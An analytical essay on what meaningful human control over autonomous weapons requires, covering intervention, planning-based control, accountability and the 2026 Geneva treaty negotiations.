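An operator could stop every wrong engagement and still not meet the conditions for human control set out by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a long-standing campaigner against autonomous weapons. In his 2016 chapter *Staying in the Loop*, Sharkey asks for a means of quickly suspending or aborting each attack, but he also asks that a person understand the situation in the target area at the time and be able to react to anything that has changed since the planning. The person must think actively about the target, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and whom else the attack might harm, and must have enough time to do so.

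There are practical and moral reasons for having operators assess a target before the machine proposes it. People who wait for a machine's proposal are prone to automation bias, so an operator who has already thought about the target should be better at spotting a bad proposal. The moral reason is that killing a person ought to be somebody's decision, which would hold even if the machine never erred. An operator who lets a countdown expire may have decided to allow the attack, or may have been distracted.

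The moral case for deliberation is weak when the target is a missile. If a ship's crew has 4 seconds to respond, requiring them to deliberate would probably get them killed without saving anyone else. Sharkey's demand is far more convincing for weapons that attack people, or vehicles with people inside, when a delay means only that a target may get away.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini build this difference into *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They give the person three roles: to act as a fail-safe when the weapon goes wrong, to be accountable for the attack, and to make the moral decision about using force. An abort button mainly serves the first role. By default, they would require a strict level of control close to Sharkey's, but states could agree on exceptions depending on what the weapon does, where it operates and what it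 attacks. A veto might be enough for a weapon that defends a position against incoming projectiles.

This position is more workable because it doesn't require the same answer for a ship's gun and a munition that targets people. But an exception based only on the weapon's intended targets would have covered the Patriot batteries that mistook two friendly jets for missiles in 2003. It would be safer to withdraw the exception when friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby.

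### Control through planning and command

Other writers doubt that control requires a power to intervene. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, yet few people would say that artillery is outside human control. The gunners choose where the shell lands, and their commander decides beforehand whether to fire.

In 2015 two Dutch government advisory bodies, one on international affairs and one on international law, applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons. They placed meaningful human control in a "wider loop", in which people decide on the objective, study the area, choose the weapon and assess the likely harm to civilians before launch. On this view, a weapon that nobody can stop after launch may still be under human control. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, a 2020 book by the legal scholar Tim McFarland, similarly argues that autonomy changes the form of human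 control instead of removing it, because the software carries out instructions people gave it earlier.

Susannah Kate Devitt (2023) has proposed recording those earlier decisions in an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. A commander would likewise deliberate in advance, authorise particular actions under particular conditions, and take responsibility for them. Devitt intends it for operations that are too fast for people to follow or too slow for them to stay attentive.

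These proposals have an advantage over supervision, because a planner with two days and a legal adviser can learn much more about a road than an operator can in 14 seconds. Trabucco notes that some environments, such as most of the sea and uninhabited deserts, pose far less risk to civilians, and using a weapon only there may prevent more wrong engagements than any supervision by an operator.

The comparison with artillery fails, however, when the weapon chooses among objects its commander has never seen. Somebody chooses where to aim a shell, but a munition permitted to attack missile launchers within an area of 25 square kilometres may mistake a fire engine's ladder for a launch tube. McFarland's point about instructions is also weaker for software that learned from examples, because nobody wrote the rule that led to the mistake.

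The medical comparison has limits too. A doctor reading a patient's directive can see that the patient never imagined the present situation, but a weapon applying a directive only checks whether the directive's conditions hold. Patients also make these decisions about their own bodies, while the people near a target have not consented.

Plans also go out of date. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those conducting military operations to take constant care to spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A commander whose drone has no radio can't comply with the duty to cancel, but may also never learn that the target has changed. That duty could thus give armies a reason not to monitor their weapons. The duty of constant care counters that incentive, but lawyers disagree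 about how much it requires after launch.

The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a middle position. In the expert group debate on autonomous weapons recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Committee's representative said that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but accepted that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

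Choosing targets whose status is unlikely to change reduces the need for late intervention. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while but returned to carrying civilians before the strike. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object during a munition's flight. Late intervention may still be needed, however, because a child may walk past the tank or its crew may surrender.

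Human control requires that people be able to prevent wrong engagements, but planners can sometimes do this before launch. They do not need an operator to monitor the weapon if little can change between the plan and the impact. That may be the case for a ten-minute attack on warships in an empty stretch of sea, but it rarely is when a weapon spends an hour over a road that civilians use.

### The military objection

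At the UN talks, Singapore's delegate raised the military objection to requiring that people be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Such a requirement would seem to imply constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. It would also be impossible to meet in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. Supervision depends on a communications link, which an enemy can jam, and a military that has to maintain one may lose to an opponent that doesn't.

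Even if all of this is true, it doesn't show that an unsupervised weapon is under human control. It shows that control has drawbacks and that a military may sometimes have good reasons to forgo it. Those reasons support arguing openly for an exception, with whatever safeguards the planners can add, but they don't justify describing a person who has 4 seconds to intervene as being in control.

Norway's delegate replied that the proposal did not call for constant direct control. If the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon then. For a gun on a ship in open water, the only such moment may be when the crew switches it on. A munition over a town may require fresh judgements throughout the flight, which makes the burden of keeping a link to it hard to avoid.

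### Who answers for a wrong engagement

A supervisor who cannot really supervise may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the nominal supervisor protects the technology and the organisation that built it by absorbing the blame for an accident. An investigator could accurately write that Trabucco's operator "failed to reject the strike".

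One reply from defenders of supervision is that the law would protect this operator, since war crimes generally require intent and knowledge. But the operator could still be reprimanded or lose their career even without intent or knowledge, and if the operator is innocent, perhaps nobody is guilty. Trabucco calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a weapon that it is hard to say who is responsible.

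Another reply is that responsibility makes people careful, and some evidence supports this. In a 2000 follow-up to their experiment on automation bias, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people they held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from that bias. But those participants could check the computer against other instruments. Accountability can't have the same benefit for an operator with no other instruments and no time to check.

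The legal doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes their subordinates commit, and a weapon isn't a subordinate in this sense. If the operator committed no crime, the doctrine may not apply. A prosecutor would then have to show that the commander's own decision to launch the weapon was criminal, for instance because the commander knew it could not tell soldiers from farmers.

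States can pay compensation when no individual is at fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Such payments help the families but give future captains little reason to check an aircraft's altitude readout.

*Statement on Box V* (2026), by the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, argues that responsibility cannot pass to machines, and that people can bear it meaningfully only if they have meaningful control. This suggests a practical rule of assigning responsibility according to the power each person could actually use. Suppose a navy's own trial shows that only 42% of aborts arrive in time when the video is five seconds late. An officer who then deploys the weapon with that video bears more responsibility than an operator who fails to stop one wrong engagement. But an operator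 who had a clear picture and a full minute to abort, and spent it on the phone, could not claim to have lacked the power to intervene.

### How proposed rules word the duty to allow intervention

Governments have discussed these questions in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a rule.

The wording of a rule on intervention can decide which weapons it allows. A rule that required an operator to be able to intervene *at any time* would prohibit most missiles, along with any munition that can't pull up in its last 3 seconds. If the rule required this only *where feasible*, a state could leave the radio out of a drone because of jamming and then argue that intervention was not feasible.

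Delegates debated several wordings between these two at the final session of the convention's group of experts, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026. They are paraphrased here from the UN's automatic transcript. The last column is an interpretation of how each wording would apply to a drone without a radio.

| Wording | Proposed by | A drone that nobody can contact after launch |
|---|---|---|
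| People keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation | Ireland | Hard to justify, except on very short flights |
| The same, including when changed circumstances require a new judgement | Norway | Acceptable only if nothing relevant is likely to change |
| People may exercise control indirectly, provided they determine that the anticipated effects will comply with the law | The group's chair | Acceptable if the determination before launch is sound |
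| Measures of control *can* include limits on the weapon, where appropriate | Israel | Acceptable if the attack itself is lawful |

Pakistan's delegate identified the weakness in the chair's wording, which could let a determination that an attack is lawful substitute for control. A state could satisfy the rule by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from the capacity to act. This is close to the difference between a formal and a usable power, and it explains why a conscientious commander is not enough to ensure control.

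Israel argued for the opposite change. Its delegate objected even to requiring a human determination, because the requirement might apply to each use, and wanted the text to focus on whether the outcome is lawful. In this view, people can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. The position is coherent, but it makes the operator's power to intervene optional.

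#### From "human control" to "control"

Earlier drafts dealt more directly with nominal supervision. A UN draft of July 2024, quoted in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), treated weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation" as operating without appropriate human involvement. Article 36 welcomed this as a way to close loopholes. Under that wording, a state could not have avoided the rules by assigning an inattentive person to a console.

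By late 2025 the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and at the September session delegations disputed the order of the words. Israel, Britain and others preferred "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan objected that "human" would then describe only the judgement, so readers might think a machine could exercise control over itself. Britain replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a military needs, and that the human judgement behind them is what matters.

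Britain is right that a software monitor can enforce a boundary better than a person can, but the monitor only checks the limits somebody gave it. Pakistan's delegate observed that people are the ones who limit the area and duration and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Oh Se-jin (2026) compared it with the June draft in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, an article for the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21. The final text no longer limits how many engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. It also drops a clause barring substantial changes to a weapon's targets or mission settings during operation unless a person made or authorised them. It no longer bans the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it omits the demands for predictability and traceability.

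Losing the cap on engagements particularly affects operators. Norway had called the cap a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent, because a person would have to reauthorise the weapon before it continued. Human Rights Watch (2026) had also asked the group to retain the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. That ability is useful, but it is only a formal power without a requirement that somebody be able to recognise a mistake in time.

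Shortly before the report's adoption, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that its references to "control and human judgement" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the UN transcript. A state that takes this view could accept the report without changing how its operators monitor weapons.

The report describes an autonomous weapon more firmly, as any system capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this description depends entirely on capability. A weapon that can attack by itself is therefore still autonomous when someone is watching it, much as under the US directive.

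The chair also explained that the exclusion for a "specific group of targets" covers, for example, a particular formation that the attack's planners have identified, but not a category of targets within which the weapon makes its own choice. A state therefore could not avoid the description by telling a drone to attack "tanks". The explanation does not settle whether the exclusion still applies once a chosen formation has scattered.

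### The November 2026 conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text on screen proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., the text contained neither phrase, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

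Løvold openly favours a treaty. The last talks took place behind closed doors, so the account of who objected to which word rests partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The outcome is not in doubt. Jurist reports that the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward".

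In a statement published as the conference ended, the Red Cross regretted its failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026). The Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Its August paper also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it thought they would pose a significant risk of breaking the law in almost any realistic combat. The ban would apply even if an operator could abort the attack.

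The United States favoured voluntary norms. It opposes new binding rules and argues that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March 2026. Trabucco, who does not oppose human control, observes that the law does not explicitly require it, though weapons and methods of war must meet existing obligations. In September, Pakistan's delegate noted some common ground with a US proposal that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before using the weapon.

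Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The expert group will again work by consensus, so either country can block any proposed duty to allow intervention.
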